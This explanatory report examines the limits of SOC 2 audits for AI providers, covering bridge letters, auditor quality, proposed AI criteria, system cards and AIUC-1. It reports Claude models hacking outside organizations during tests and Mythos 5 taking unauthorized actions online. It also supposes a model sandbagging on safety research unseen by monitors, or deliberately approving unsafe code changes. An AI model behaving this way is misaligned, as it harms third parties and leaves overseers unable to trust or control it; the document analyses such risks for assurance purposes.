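Badges are an even weaker guide to dates. According to a notice in Iterative's report, a company may use the AICPA's SOC logo for 12 months after the date of the report. That date falls after the end of the period the report covers, so a company could still properly display the logo when the newest evidence behind it was 14 or 15 months old.

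### A model released after the period ended

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, months after the period covered by its latest SOC 2 report ended. A company that uses this model through the API has an auditor's opinion on the API's controls up to 30 June, but not on how they have worked since the release.

The report is still useful to that company. If OpenAI runs the new model on the same systems as its older ones, the same rules probably apply to which employees can see customers' prompts and when OpenAI deletes them. Controls that worked throughout the previous year are likely to still be working in December.

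The auditor also could not have tested whether OpenAI followed its own approval procedure when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether engineers gave themselves extra server access during release week and forgot to remove it. If the model came with a new store for customers' files, the auditor could not have tested whether the deletion program covered it. OpenAI would still describe the API as in scope throughout, because it lists its scope by product, not by model.

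Customers may not find answers to these questions in the next report either. If it covers the year to June 2027, the period will include the launch, but the auditor will probably test a sample of that year's software changes, and the launch may not be in the sample. Customers may also have moved to a newer model by the time they read the report.

For Google's Gemini models, the gap is usually shorter. The newest report available on 6 December would not cover a model released on 1 August 2026, but the report due in late December would cover the model's first three months.

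### What a bridge letter adds

A bridge letter is a statement by management about the time between the end of the period covered by the last report and a later date, such as the end of the customer's financial year. Google's letters summarize any material changes or problems in its controls since that period ended. For example, a customer whose financial year ends on 31 December can use the report for the year to 31 October and a letter issued in early January that covers November and December.

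Google writes bridge letters monthly, but customers can download only those covering periods that end in March, June, September or December, and have to ask sales or support staff for the others. On 6 December 2026, the newest downloadable letter should therefore cover the period to 30 September. That leaves 67 days without even a statement from management, though Google may be able to supply a later letter on request. AWS updates its version, the "SOC Continued Operations Letter", in the first week of each month. OpenAI's announcements don't mention a bridge letter, so customers who need one have to ask.

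Nobody independent checks a bridge letter. Google calls its letters "attestations", which could mislead readers. An accountant's attestation report involves tests and an opinion, and a bridge letter has neither. Management decides which changes and problems are material enough to mention. A manager who doesn't know that a control has stopped working can honestly sign a letter saying nothing has changed.

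A letter does not extend the period covered by the auditor's opinion, but it is still worth having because it puts a specific statement on record. If OpenAI gave a customer a letter stating that its controls had not changed materially from July to December 2026, the customer would have some reason to think that the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra had not altered them. The customer would also have more reason to complain if the statement turned out to be false.

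Google Cloud does not issue bridge letters for its SOC 3 and refers people to the SOC 2 letters instead. Members of the public who can get only the SOC 3 may therefore have no information about the months since the period it covers ended.

### How much weight the opinion can bear

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work properly. During 2026, the accounting profession became openly worried that some auditors do not.

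In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for SOC examinations. Some promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most cannot sign a SOC report because they are not accounting firms, so some have built networks of accountants, often small firms, to sign the reports. Marketing for these referrals sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that with some reports "you can compare any five" and find that only the client's logo differs.

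The journal belongs to the AICPA, and the accountants it quotes work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they have an interest in this argument. Vendors reply that their tools make the examinations more efficient and accessible. The accountants partly agree, because a tool that collects evidence directly from a client's systems avoids the exchange of dozens of screenshots. They object to auditors who let the tool replace their own judgment. In April, the journal also warned in *SOC Engagements* that a contract with a tool vendor can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

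A more serious accusation became public in March. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. If this is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on worthless reports. Delve denies it, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

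The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review, in which an outside accountant checks an accounting firm's work. In May 2026 it warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or reviewers see other warning signs, they may select several examinations, often about five, led by different partners. They then compare the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not consider each client's own risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it does not meet professional standards in all material respects. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours spent on SOC 2 examinations as a risk factor.

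Comparing reports is a sensible way to catch copying, since five identical reports are enough to reveal it even at a firm that issues a thousand. It is less likely to catch an auditor who did careless work for one client. Peer review is also slow. According to the *Peer Review Annual Report 2025*, firms need a review every three years, and each review covers only one year of work. A bad report may never be reviewed, or may be reviewed long after a customer has relied on it.

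Readers can make some of these checks themselves. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests asking whether the report fits the particular system, whether the controls reflect the industry's risks and whether the tests suit the controls. The system description in METR's report is specific, and explains, for example, how METR protects the identity of unreleased models. But many of the controls would suit almost any software company, including one about deleting customers' data when they "leave the service", although METR runs the platform only for its own use. The introduction to the controls also refers to design "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like wording left over from a Type 2 template. Standard wording is common in SOC reports and does not show that the auditor did poor work, but it means readers learn less about METR from the list of controls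 than they might expect from its length.

Nobody has shown that these problems affect the SOC reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The AICPA's warnings about fast reports name no provider and mainly concern small firms that sign many similar reports. Google's and Amazon's auditors do not fit that description, although a large firm can also do careless work. OpenAI refers publicly only to "an independent third-party auditor", and Anthropic's public list of credentials does not name one. Customers of either company can find the auditor's name in the signed opinion and ask the firm for its latest peer review results.

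## Why model behaviour, alignment and dangerous capabilities fall outside the opinion

An auditor can test an AI company's controls for a whole year, find no exceptions, and still have no view on how the company's models behave. A favourable SOC 2 opinion does not cover alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers intend. It does not cover dangerous capabilities either, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to hack into a network without human help. This follows from how the examination works:

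1. The auditor gives an opinion on controls and on management's description of the system that contains them.
2. The auditor judges the controls by whether they give reasonable assurance that the provider met its service commitments and system requirements, using the trust services criteria for the chosen categories.
3. None of the criteria concerns a model's conduct, goals or abilities.
4. A favourable opinion therefore neither supports nor undermines a claim about those things.

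### What the criteria cover

Most of the argument depends on the claim that no criterion concerns model behaviour. The AICPA's text supports this claim, although some of its wording could suggest otherwise.

CC1.1, for example, requires "a commitment to integrity and ethical values", but its points of focus are all about people, such as directors, staff and contractors. An AI company whose employees are honest could satisfy CC1.1 even if its model produced deceptive output. The other common criteria concern how people run a company and secure its systems.

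The AICPA also lists "misuse of software" among the things that security controls prevent or detect, alongside system failure, stolen information and improper access. Those other items all harm the provider's systems or the information in them. Using a chatbot to plan an attack is misuse of software in the everyday sense, but the AICPA does not extend security controls to protecting the public from the service.

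The availability category has even less to do with model behaviour. The AICPA states that it does not address what functions a system performs or how easily people can use the system for their tasks, so a chatbot that responds immediately can be fully available even if every answer is wrong.

Confidentiality comes closer to covering model behaviour, because a model that repeated one customer's documents to another would break the provider's promise to keep them private. The auditor would still examine the controls meant to prevent the leak, such as separate storage for each customer's files, rather than prompt the model to see what it revealed. A provider can also leave its models out of the controls altogether, as AWS did for the models on Bedrock.

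A provider's promise about model behaviour would not by itself bring that behaviour into the examination, because the auditor considers commitments only as they relate to the categories in the examination. If OpenAI told all its customers that its models refuse to help with weapons, for example, that commitment would have little to do with whether the service is secure or available, or whether it keeps information confidential.

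### Why there is no criterion for alignment

An accountant can give an opinion only by measuring something against suitable criteria. The AICPA explains that the attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, free from bias and complete, and to allow "reasonably consistent measurements". Two auditors checking whether a company has encrypted a database should get the same answer, but if they tried to judge whether a model was honest, they might ask it different questions and reach opposite, defensible conclusions.

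Accountants could still report on model behaviour if someone published good enough criteria, because the standards allow qualitative measurements as well as numbers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a separate certification for business risks from AI systems and agents. The trust services criteria leave out alignment because the AICPA wrote them for a different purpose.

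### How much a favourable opinion should change a reader's mind

A little probability shows why the opinion is not evidence about alignment. Suppose a buyer believes there is a one in ten chance that a model deceives its developers during tests, and then learns that the developer has received a favourable SOC 2 opinion. The odds that the model is honest change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(favourable opinion | honest model) ÷ P(favourable opinion | deceptive model)

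The auditor examines evidence such as login rules, backups and deletion records, which would probably look the same whether or not the company's model was deceptive. A buyer who put the chance of deception at one in ten before reading the report should therefore still put it at about one in ten afterwards.

A company with disciplined security may also be more likely to test its models carefully. If so, an unqualified opinion should make a buyer slightly more confident that the company's model is honest. The effect is probably small, and it does little to help a buyer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer SOC 2 reports. Similarly, if an auditor qualified an opinion because a company was slow to close former employees' accounts, the buyer would have reason to worry about customers' data but very little reason to think the company's model was dangerous.

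### Processing integrity is the nearest candidate

Of the five categories, processing integrity most plausibly covers what a model produces. The AICPA defines it as system processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives". It adds that the category addresses whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist" and work without error, delay, omission or manipulation. Taken alone, that explanation could cover much of what people worry about in AI, such as a legal assistant that fails its purpose by inventing court cases.

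The five criteria in the category are narrower:

- PI1.1: the provider gives users the information they need about the processing, including definitions of data and product specifications.
- PI1.2: it has controls over the completeness and accuracy of inputs.
- PI1.3: it has controls over the processing itself.
- PI1.4: it delivers output completely, accurately, on time and "in accordance with specifications".
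- PI1.5: it stores inputs, work in progress and outputs completely and accurately.

Payroll software shows how these criteria normally work. An employee who works 40 hours at $20 an hour should get $800. The specification determines the right answer, so if the software pays $780, the auditor can tell that something went wrong.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it answers 1934 instead of 1932. The service received the whole question, sent it to the model the user had chosen, returned the full answer to the right person within seconds, and saved an exact copy. It could meet all five criteria. The points of focus under PI1.4 cover protecting output, sending it only to the intended people, delivering all of it and keeping records, but not whether the statements in it are true. A chatbot's specification also does not contain the right answer to every question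 a user might ask.

Processing integrity can support some narrow claims about quality. A speech transcription provider could promise no more than five errors per hundred words on a fixed set of recordings, test each new version on that set, and hold back any version that did worse. An auditor could check that the provider had run the tests and followed the rule. One point of focus under PI1.1 suggests that a provider whose service includes data should state how accurate and how uncertain the data is. It is much harder to write a specification like this for honesty on every subject a user might raise.

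None of this helps OpenAI's customers, because OpenAI's stated categories do not include processing integrity.

### Five claims about an AI service

The table applies the argument to five claims a provider might make, assuming a Type 2 report and a system description in which management has included the relevant systems and controls.

| Claim | Does a SOC 2 report reach it? | What the auditor can examine |
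|---|---|---|
| The provider encrypts stored prompts | Fully | Encryption settings and records of changes to them |
| The provider protects model weights from theft | Partly | Who can reach the copies inside the system boundary, and whether alarms work |
| Someone approves model updates before release | Fully | A sample of updates and their approval records |
| The model refuses requests for help with weapons | Not at all | At most, whether a filter around the model was switched on |
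| The model does not deceive its overseers | Not at all | Nothing that bears on the claim |

An auditor can say clearly whether prompts are encrypted, because encryption is either on or off. But encryption is not compulsory, and the AICPA mentions it only in a point of focus, for use where a company considers it appropriate given the risks. A customer therefore needs to look for a specific control in the report, such as METR's statement that it encrypts its databases. Encryption also doesn't stop employees who hold the keys from reading prompts, and preventing that requires separate controls.

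The AICPA's explanation of security includes "theft or other unauthorized removal of information or system resources", which fits the theft of model weights. CC6.7 also requires a company to restrict the movement and removal of information to authorized users. An auditor could therefore test whether an engineer can copy the weights from a live server without anyone noticing.

The opinion can still cover only part of the claim, because some copies may lie outside the system boundary and the provider may never have promised customers that it could keep out foreign spies. Controls that would stop a careless employee might be enough for a favourable opinion but far too weak to stop professional spies.

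The change management criteria cover whether a company makes changes through a controlled process and prevents unauthorized ones. If a provider puts model updates through that process, the auditor can check a sample to confirm that someone approved each update before release.

A SOC auditor checks that the company followed its procedure for approving a model, but does not repeat the safety tests or decide whether the model should have been released. Unless the control specifies which tests must come first, a manager who approves a model after three weeks of safety tests may leave the same record as one who approves it after a brief glance. Some providers may also release models through a separate procedure that the system description does not include, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says publicly which procedure its auditor examined.

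No criterion requires the auditor to send the model requests for help with weapons to see whether it refuses. At most, an auditor might examine a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. If management listed the filter as a control, the auditor could check that it stayed on throughout the period and that only authorized staff could change it. A customer would then know that the filter was running, but not what share of dangerous requests it caught or how the model responded to the rest.

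**Deceiving overseers.** Auditors interview employees and inspect records, but evidence about whether a model deceives people has to come from studying the model. An audit could still detect the effects of deception when an AI model operates a control. Companies increasingly use AI this way, according to KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the notice for a webcast on AI and SOC examinations. Suppose a model reviews every software change and is supposed to reject unsafe ones. If an auditor repeated the review on a sample and found changes the model should have rejected but had approved, the auditor would record an exception. This would show that the control had failed, but not whether the model had made a mistake or had deliberately let the changes through.

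### How the argument applies to incidents

If the argument is right, SOC 2 reports should be relevant to failures of access and configuration but not to discoveries about what models do or can do. Three invented cases and a series of real incidents from 2026 illustrate this distinction.

Suppose first that intruders enter an AI company's business systems through a supplier's software. They copy some customers' contact details but do not reach any model weights or conversations.

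A SOC 2 examination can cover this kind of failure, because the criteria address system access and supplier risks. The company's auditor would have examined the relevant controls only if management had included these business systems in the system description. Customers could check whether the company's next report mentioned the incident. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, notes that the AICPA's 2022 guidance on system descriptions covers when a provider should disclose a significant incident.

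On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. It later disclosed a fourth case. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and said that its models were not "perfectly aligned", according to TechSpot. A SOC 2 examination could address only the security failure. A misconfigured test environment is a failed control, which an auditor could in principle find. But the three July incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic, and that environment was probably outside the service that Anthropic's auditor examined. No control in a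 SOC 2 report would show whether a model stops when it encounters signs that its targets are real.

In a separate case, the conduct occurred without the misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An auditor who checked the model's internet connection would have found it working as the testers intended.

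A model might also underperform without disclosing it. Suppose a developer gives its model matched coding tasks, and the model completes fewer of them when researchers describe the work as safety research than when they describe it as research to make AI more capable. Suppose also that the developer's monitors had not detected the difference.

This finding does not imply that a SOC 2 control failed. The service could have kept every prompt private, stayed online and delivered all of the model's output while the model held back effort. Holding back effort would count as an "omission" under processing integrity only if it departed from a specification, and the developer would have needed to promise a certain standard of work on these tasks. The developer found the problem by comparing the model's performance under two descriptions of the same kind of work, which is an experiment on a model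 and not a test of controls.

The last hypothetical case is about a dangerous capability. Outside testers switch off a new model's safeguards and find that it can break into a simulated company network without human help.

An auditor could examine the developer's API in the same week, correctly find that the controls worked, and have no reason to mention this result, because a model's ability to attack networks is not a defect in the API's controls. That ability still affects SOC reports, since attackers with similar models make every company's systems harder to defend. EY argues that, with AI speeding up attacks, control descriptions such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer be enough. Auditors may therefore come to expect stronger controls at OpenAI and other companies, while still giving no opinion on the models.

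### What auditors can attest about AI

Some accounting firms believe SOC 2 can do much more for AI than these examples suggest. Baker Tilly argues that companies can build AI controls into the existing framework, including controls over what models produce. A company could train its models only on approved data, test them for accuracy, bias and error rates before release, record every new version, and log and correct errors in their output. Baker Tilly says the auditor may consider controls over a model's inputs, processing and outputs when an examination includes processing integrity.

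This position is reasonable and fits the criteria. Suppose a company sells software that helps banks decide on loans, and promises to test each version for differences in approval rates between men and women. It sets a limit of three percentage points and holds back any version that exceeds it. If the company releases four versions in a year, the auditor can inspect the results for all four, check that the tests used the data that management described, and confirm that no version above the limit went live. A bank would then have independent evidence that the tests took place.

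The opinion would still not establish that the software was fair. The company chose the limit, the test data and the groups to compare, and the software might treat older applicants badly without the company breaking any promise. The auditor would attest to the company's testing procedure, and the bank would have to decide whether that procedure was adequate.

Good governance makes it more likely that someone at a company will notice and fix a problem with a model. It does not ensure that the model behaves ethically, and the criteria give an auditor no way to check whether it does. Baker Tilly therefore overstates the effect of COSO, the general framework behind many of the criteria, when it suggests that following it can help ensure that AI systems "align with ethical standards". Baker Tilly also sells SOC examinations, so it has an interest in a broad view of what they can cover.

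Large firms are moving in the same direction. KPMG (2026) announced that it was introducing an opinion on companies' "AI governance and controls" through an approach it calls SOC 2+, which extends the SOC principles. KPMG promises reasonable assurance, as in an ordinary SOC 2 examination. KPMG's webcast notice also includes the reliability, bias and explainability of models among the risks that may matter in a SOC examination. In both cases the accountant would examine how a company manages its AI, a more modest aim than vouching for the AI's output.

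The disagreement is mainly about how much a reader can infer from good controls. With payroll software, controls over inputs, calculations and changes give strong assurance that pay is correct, because the same program should give the same result from the same inputs. A language model can have equally good controls and still give a false or harmful answer to a question that nobody tested. Auditors can attest to controls around AI, but their clients' customers would be wrong to treat that as an opinion on the model's answers.

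### What the AICPA has proposed

The AICPA is now trying to cover AI more explicitly in SOC 2. On 28 October 2026, it published new trust services criteria as an exposure draft, a proposal open for public comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*; announcement carried by the Targeted News Service).

The draft would keep the five categories but cut the criteria from 61 to 50, according to Fitzgerald, who writes for Secureframe, a seller of compliance software.

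| Category | Current criteria | Proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Security (common criteria) | 33 | 20 |
| Availability | 3 | 4 |
| Processing integrity | 5 | 5 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 50 |

The AICPA would merge overlapping criteria and drop the references to COSO, but having fewer criteria need not weaken examinations. It would also add a criterion on testing whether a service can recover from disruption and another on disposing of data. Change management would grow from one criterion to three, which could make a report more informative about the approval of model updates if the provider counted a new model as a change to the system.

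The AI material is in the points of focus. Umesh reports that the new ones cover:

- AI governance
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words or hides instructions so that a model does something it should not
- data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in training data to change what a model learns
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
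- risks from automated decisions

These topics would appear throughout the criteria. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI wording in 17 of the 50 criteria, including 12 of the 20 common criteria. The points of focus for processing integrity, for example, would address AI used in inputs, processing and outputs. Other points of focus would address staff who use unapproved AI tools and companies that rely on outside AI models.

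If the AICPA adopts the draft, auditors will probably ask AI companies more questions about their models. Points of focus are optional, but Fitzgerald expects auditors to use them when planning tests. A provider might respond by documenting controls it had not described before, such as a monthly test of whether hidden instructions in a document can take over its assistant. Customers with access to the SOC 2 report could then see how the auditor tested that control and whether it found any exceptions.

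The auditor's opinion would still be about controls. Suppose the provider runs its test every month, the attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, and engineers investigate each success as their procedure requires. If the provider has not promised a particular success rate, the auditor could find that the control worked every month.

The same limit applies to monitoring. Under the draft, an auditor might confirm that a company's monitors ran every day and that staff reviewed the alerts. That would be useful, but a company could pass such a test even if its monitors failed to detect the behaviour that mattered most.

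Points of focus on training data could lead auditors to look more closely at how companies make models, a subject largely missing from the product lists that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But management would still set the system boundary, and a company that left out its training systems could probably still meet the criteria for the service it sells. The draft also adds no category for a model's safety or honesty. The auditor's opinion would still not cover the claims in the earlier table about refusing weapons requests and deceiving overseers.

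Guidance on how auditors would apply the criteria to AI is also still being developed, according to Fitzgerald's account of the draft. Two firms could therefore treat the same point of focus quite differently in the first reports. One might inspect a company's AI policy, while the other might test how staff responded to a sample of alerts from the company's monitors.

A separate draft would update the description criteria, which determine what management must tell readers about the system. O'Bannon reported on it on 17 November, although Fitzgerald dates both drafts to October. Description criteria could settle whether a provider has to name the models and training systems inside its boundary, which the trust services criteria do not. A rule requiring this would not give readers an opinion on any model, but they would no longer have to guess whether the controls over weights and model updates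 applied to the model they use. Anyone can download the drafts from the AICPA's website with a free account and suggest such a rule.

If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 31 December 2027, although providers may adopt them early. Fitzgerald warns that accounting firms may interpret that date differently when a report's period spans it.

How OpenAI's auditor dates an engagement could shift by a year when OpenAI's reports must start using the new criteria. Its latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026. If OpenAI keeps to yearly periods and the auditor dates an engagement from the start of the period, the first report that must use the new criteria will cover July 2028 to June 2029. If the auditor instead dates the engagement from when it begins work, and begins in early 2028, the report for July 2027 to June 2028 would have to use them.

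## Where claims about behaviour and danger are made and who checks them

A customer who wants to know how a model behaves has to turn to its developer, which isn't always the company that runs it. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the developer is Anthropic, not AWS. Most of what developers publish about their models is on their websites, where anyone can read it without an account or a non-disclosure agreement.

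### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card is a developer's account of one model or a few closely related ones. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family. The card covers training, benchmark scores, known limitations and the results of safety tests, including red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful or deceptive.

A frontier safety framework covers all of a developer's most capable models. In it, the developer names the abilities that would worry it most and commits to certain steps if a model comes close to having them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and notes that every policy METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must act. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that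 copy themselves and keep running without human help, and models that automate AI research. As a model approaches a threshold, the developer has to protect its weights against more sophisticated thieves and add safeguards to the service.

A developer may promise in its framework to protect its model weights from spies, even if it has made no such service commitment to customers.

| Developer | Safety framework | Where it reports on a particular model |
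|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | System card |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | System card and Risk Reports |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Model card and, for some models, a separate report under the framework |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Its own documentation for Microsoft models; OpenAI's system cards for OpenAI models |

Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader than its system cards, and it uses the cards to update the conclusions of earlier reports. The newest card may describe only what has changed, so a reader may need an older document for the full argument.

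Unlike the public product lists for SOC reports, system cards can also cover models that customers cannot buy. In one earlier card, Anthropic said it was using the model only in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners, and that its findings would inform the release of later models.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on six points

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of one model in two versions on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. A SOC 2 report on Anthropic's API would not need to distinguish between the two versions, but a system card does, because the same abilities carry different risks depending on the safeguards and the users.

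In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, reviews the system card for both versions. The card covers subjects including biological threats, hacking, safeguards and prompt injection, and includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities. The table compares the card with Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 report.

| Point | SOC 2 Type 2 report | System card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
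|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim? | Anthropic's management, with an opinion from an outside accountant | Anthropic |
| Against what criteria? | The AICPA's trust services criteria, applied to Anthropic's commitments to customers | Mainly Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who tested? | The accountant | Anthropic, with some testing by METR |
| Over what period? | A past period, whose dates Anthropic does not publish | Mainly the time before the model's release |
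| What form does the conclusion take? | One of four standard opinions, plus a list of tests and exceptions | Test results and Anthropic's judgments in its own words |
| Who may read it? | People to whom Anthropic gives a copy, subject to the auditor's restriction | Anyone |

In the card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the model had reached "CB-1", a level at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached "CB-2", at which a model could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

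No SOC report would contain this kind of information. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, did most of the testing and decided whether the model had crossed them. Two biologists could disagree about whether the same results show that a model can replace a rare expert, and the answer helps determine which safeguards the model needs.

The terms developers use for their conclusions have no standard meaning either. In the same card, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as "low" because the model was much less capable than the company's human researchers. Another developer could call the same risk "moderate", whereas an accountant's "unqualified" opinion means much the same at any firm.

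The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how errors can reach publication. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. It also corrected the description of the BenchCAD benchmark, which had included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Anthropic listed both corrections in the card, which is good practice. But no outsider had to approve the card before publication, and an accountant who compared the summary with the later sections would have had a good chance of noticing the mismatched risk ratings.

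The public can therefore read the claims in documents such as system cards, which no accountant has attested, but not most of the claims that accountants have attested. Neither arrangement is clearly better, because a SOC 2 report is backed by a professional who can lose a licence for careless work, while a system card is open to criticism from anyone.

Reviewers criticize and compare the system cards. Mowshowitz titled one section of the review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Reviewers can notice a missing number or a definition that has changed since the last card, but they can't tell from the document whether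 the developer ran its tests properly. Checking that requires testing the model.

### What outside evaluators do

Anthropic lists three organizations that have tested its models: METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives outside evaluators access through its API, with settings that prevent Anthropic from storing the content of their tests. This keeps the tests confidential and should make it harder for a later model to learn the answers in training.

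METR, whose SOC 2 report covers the security of its testing platform, mainly studies what models can do without human help. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of automated AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR also published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). That acceleration depends on how a company uses its models as well as on how capable they are, so testing a model alone could not measure it.

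The UK institute can test conditions that customers never see. For example, it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and found direct evidence of unauthorized conduct.

These findings are still not attestation opinions, because evaluators normally report what a model did in certain tests rather than judging management's claims against criteria set in advance. Evaluators often have to create new tests because models become too capable for the old ones, and two evaluators testing the same ability may use methods that are hard to compare.

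An evaluator's agreement also covers only what it tested. METR's findings on AI research are not evidence for Anthropic's judgment about chemical weapons, although both appear in the same card.

The accounting profession's rules on independence and peer review do not bind METR or the institute as evaluators, but that doesn't make them less independent in practice. Unlike an audit firm, a government institute doesn't need repeat business from the companies it tests. But an evaluator without legal powers depends on the developer for access, and the developer can influence which version it tests and for how long. Anthropic also says that it may fund outside evaluations. The evaluator's own report and its account of its access and funding are worth reading, since a developer's one-sentence summary may leave out reservations.

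Finding a dangerous ability in a model is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Testers who get a model to break into a simulated network have shown that it can do so under those conditions. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have needed more time or better tools. Careful evaluators therefore state how hard they tried, and "no evidence of danger" carries little weight without that information.

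### Adding AI criteria to a SOC 2 examination

Accountants can bring AI into a SOC 2 examination by adding criteria from another framework, as Microsoft already does for Azure with a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance. The alliance has since written a similar catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), it sets out what auditors should check at companies that train models. Among other things, they should:

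- take a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing, privacy evaluation and bias assessment before release
- check that the company signs its model weights, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment
- confirm that independent audits cover the training environments and data pipelines as well as the live service
- confirm that the company regularly red-teams its models and uses the findings to improve its filters

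If OpenAI's or Anthropic's auditor worked through this list and reported the results, customers would learn much that the companies' public pages omit, such as whether the examination covered the training systems. They would also have independent evidence that safety tests took place before each release in the sample.

Most of these checks are still about procedure. The control on outputs requires a company to filter or block "unwanted behaviour according to organisational policies" and the law, so the company largely decides what counts as unwanted. The auditor confirms that red teaming happened and that someone acted on the findings, but does not have to repeat the exercise.

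One guideline deals more directly with the model. If a model can act as an agent, the auditor should evaluate its internal safety mechanisms, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests. The auditor could read the developer's test results or send the model a few hundred requests, and these methods would produce very different evidence. The alliance tells auditors to use professional judgment, so readers have to check the report's description of the test to see which method the auditor used.

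In November 2025, the Journal of Accountancy reported an EY interviewee's view that auditors look to outside frameworks, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but have to supplement them, sometimes with help from software developers. Several AI companies hold management-system certificates based on ISO/IEC 42001.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails, changing files or issuing refunds. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells certification, auditing and insurance. Unlike a SOC 2 examination, AIUC-1 certification includes tests of what the product does.

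Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes six areas that the standard covers:

| Area | Examples of what an assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks, and use of customers' data for training without permission |
| Security | Prompt injection, attempts to bypass safeguards, and access controls |
| Safety | Harmful outputs, and human review of those that the system flags |
| Reliability | False statements and unauthorized use of tools |
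| Accountability | Named owners, approval procedures and plans for failures |
| Society | Guardrails against hacking, misuse and threats to national security |

An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and technical safeguards, then helps the company fix them. It tests the product with attacks and other difficult situations, and an auditor examines the evidence. Some tests recur more often than a typical SOC 2 report, which is annual. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that outside experts test an agent's use of tools at least every three months.

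KPMG (2026) obtained the certificate in August for aIQ Capture, an agent it developed. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests for problems including false statements, harmful content and prompt injection. KPMG did not announce how many the agent passed.

If a product passed all 900 tests and they were a random sample of real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.33%, by the same calculation as for the sample of 25 software changes. At that rate, a product handling 30,000 requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. If only 100 of the tests concerned prompt injection, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3% on such attacks. Real tests are deliberately difficult, not random, so the true rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but attackers will look for cases the testers missed.

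### Who does the checking under AIUC-1

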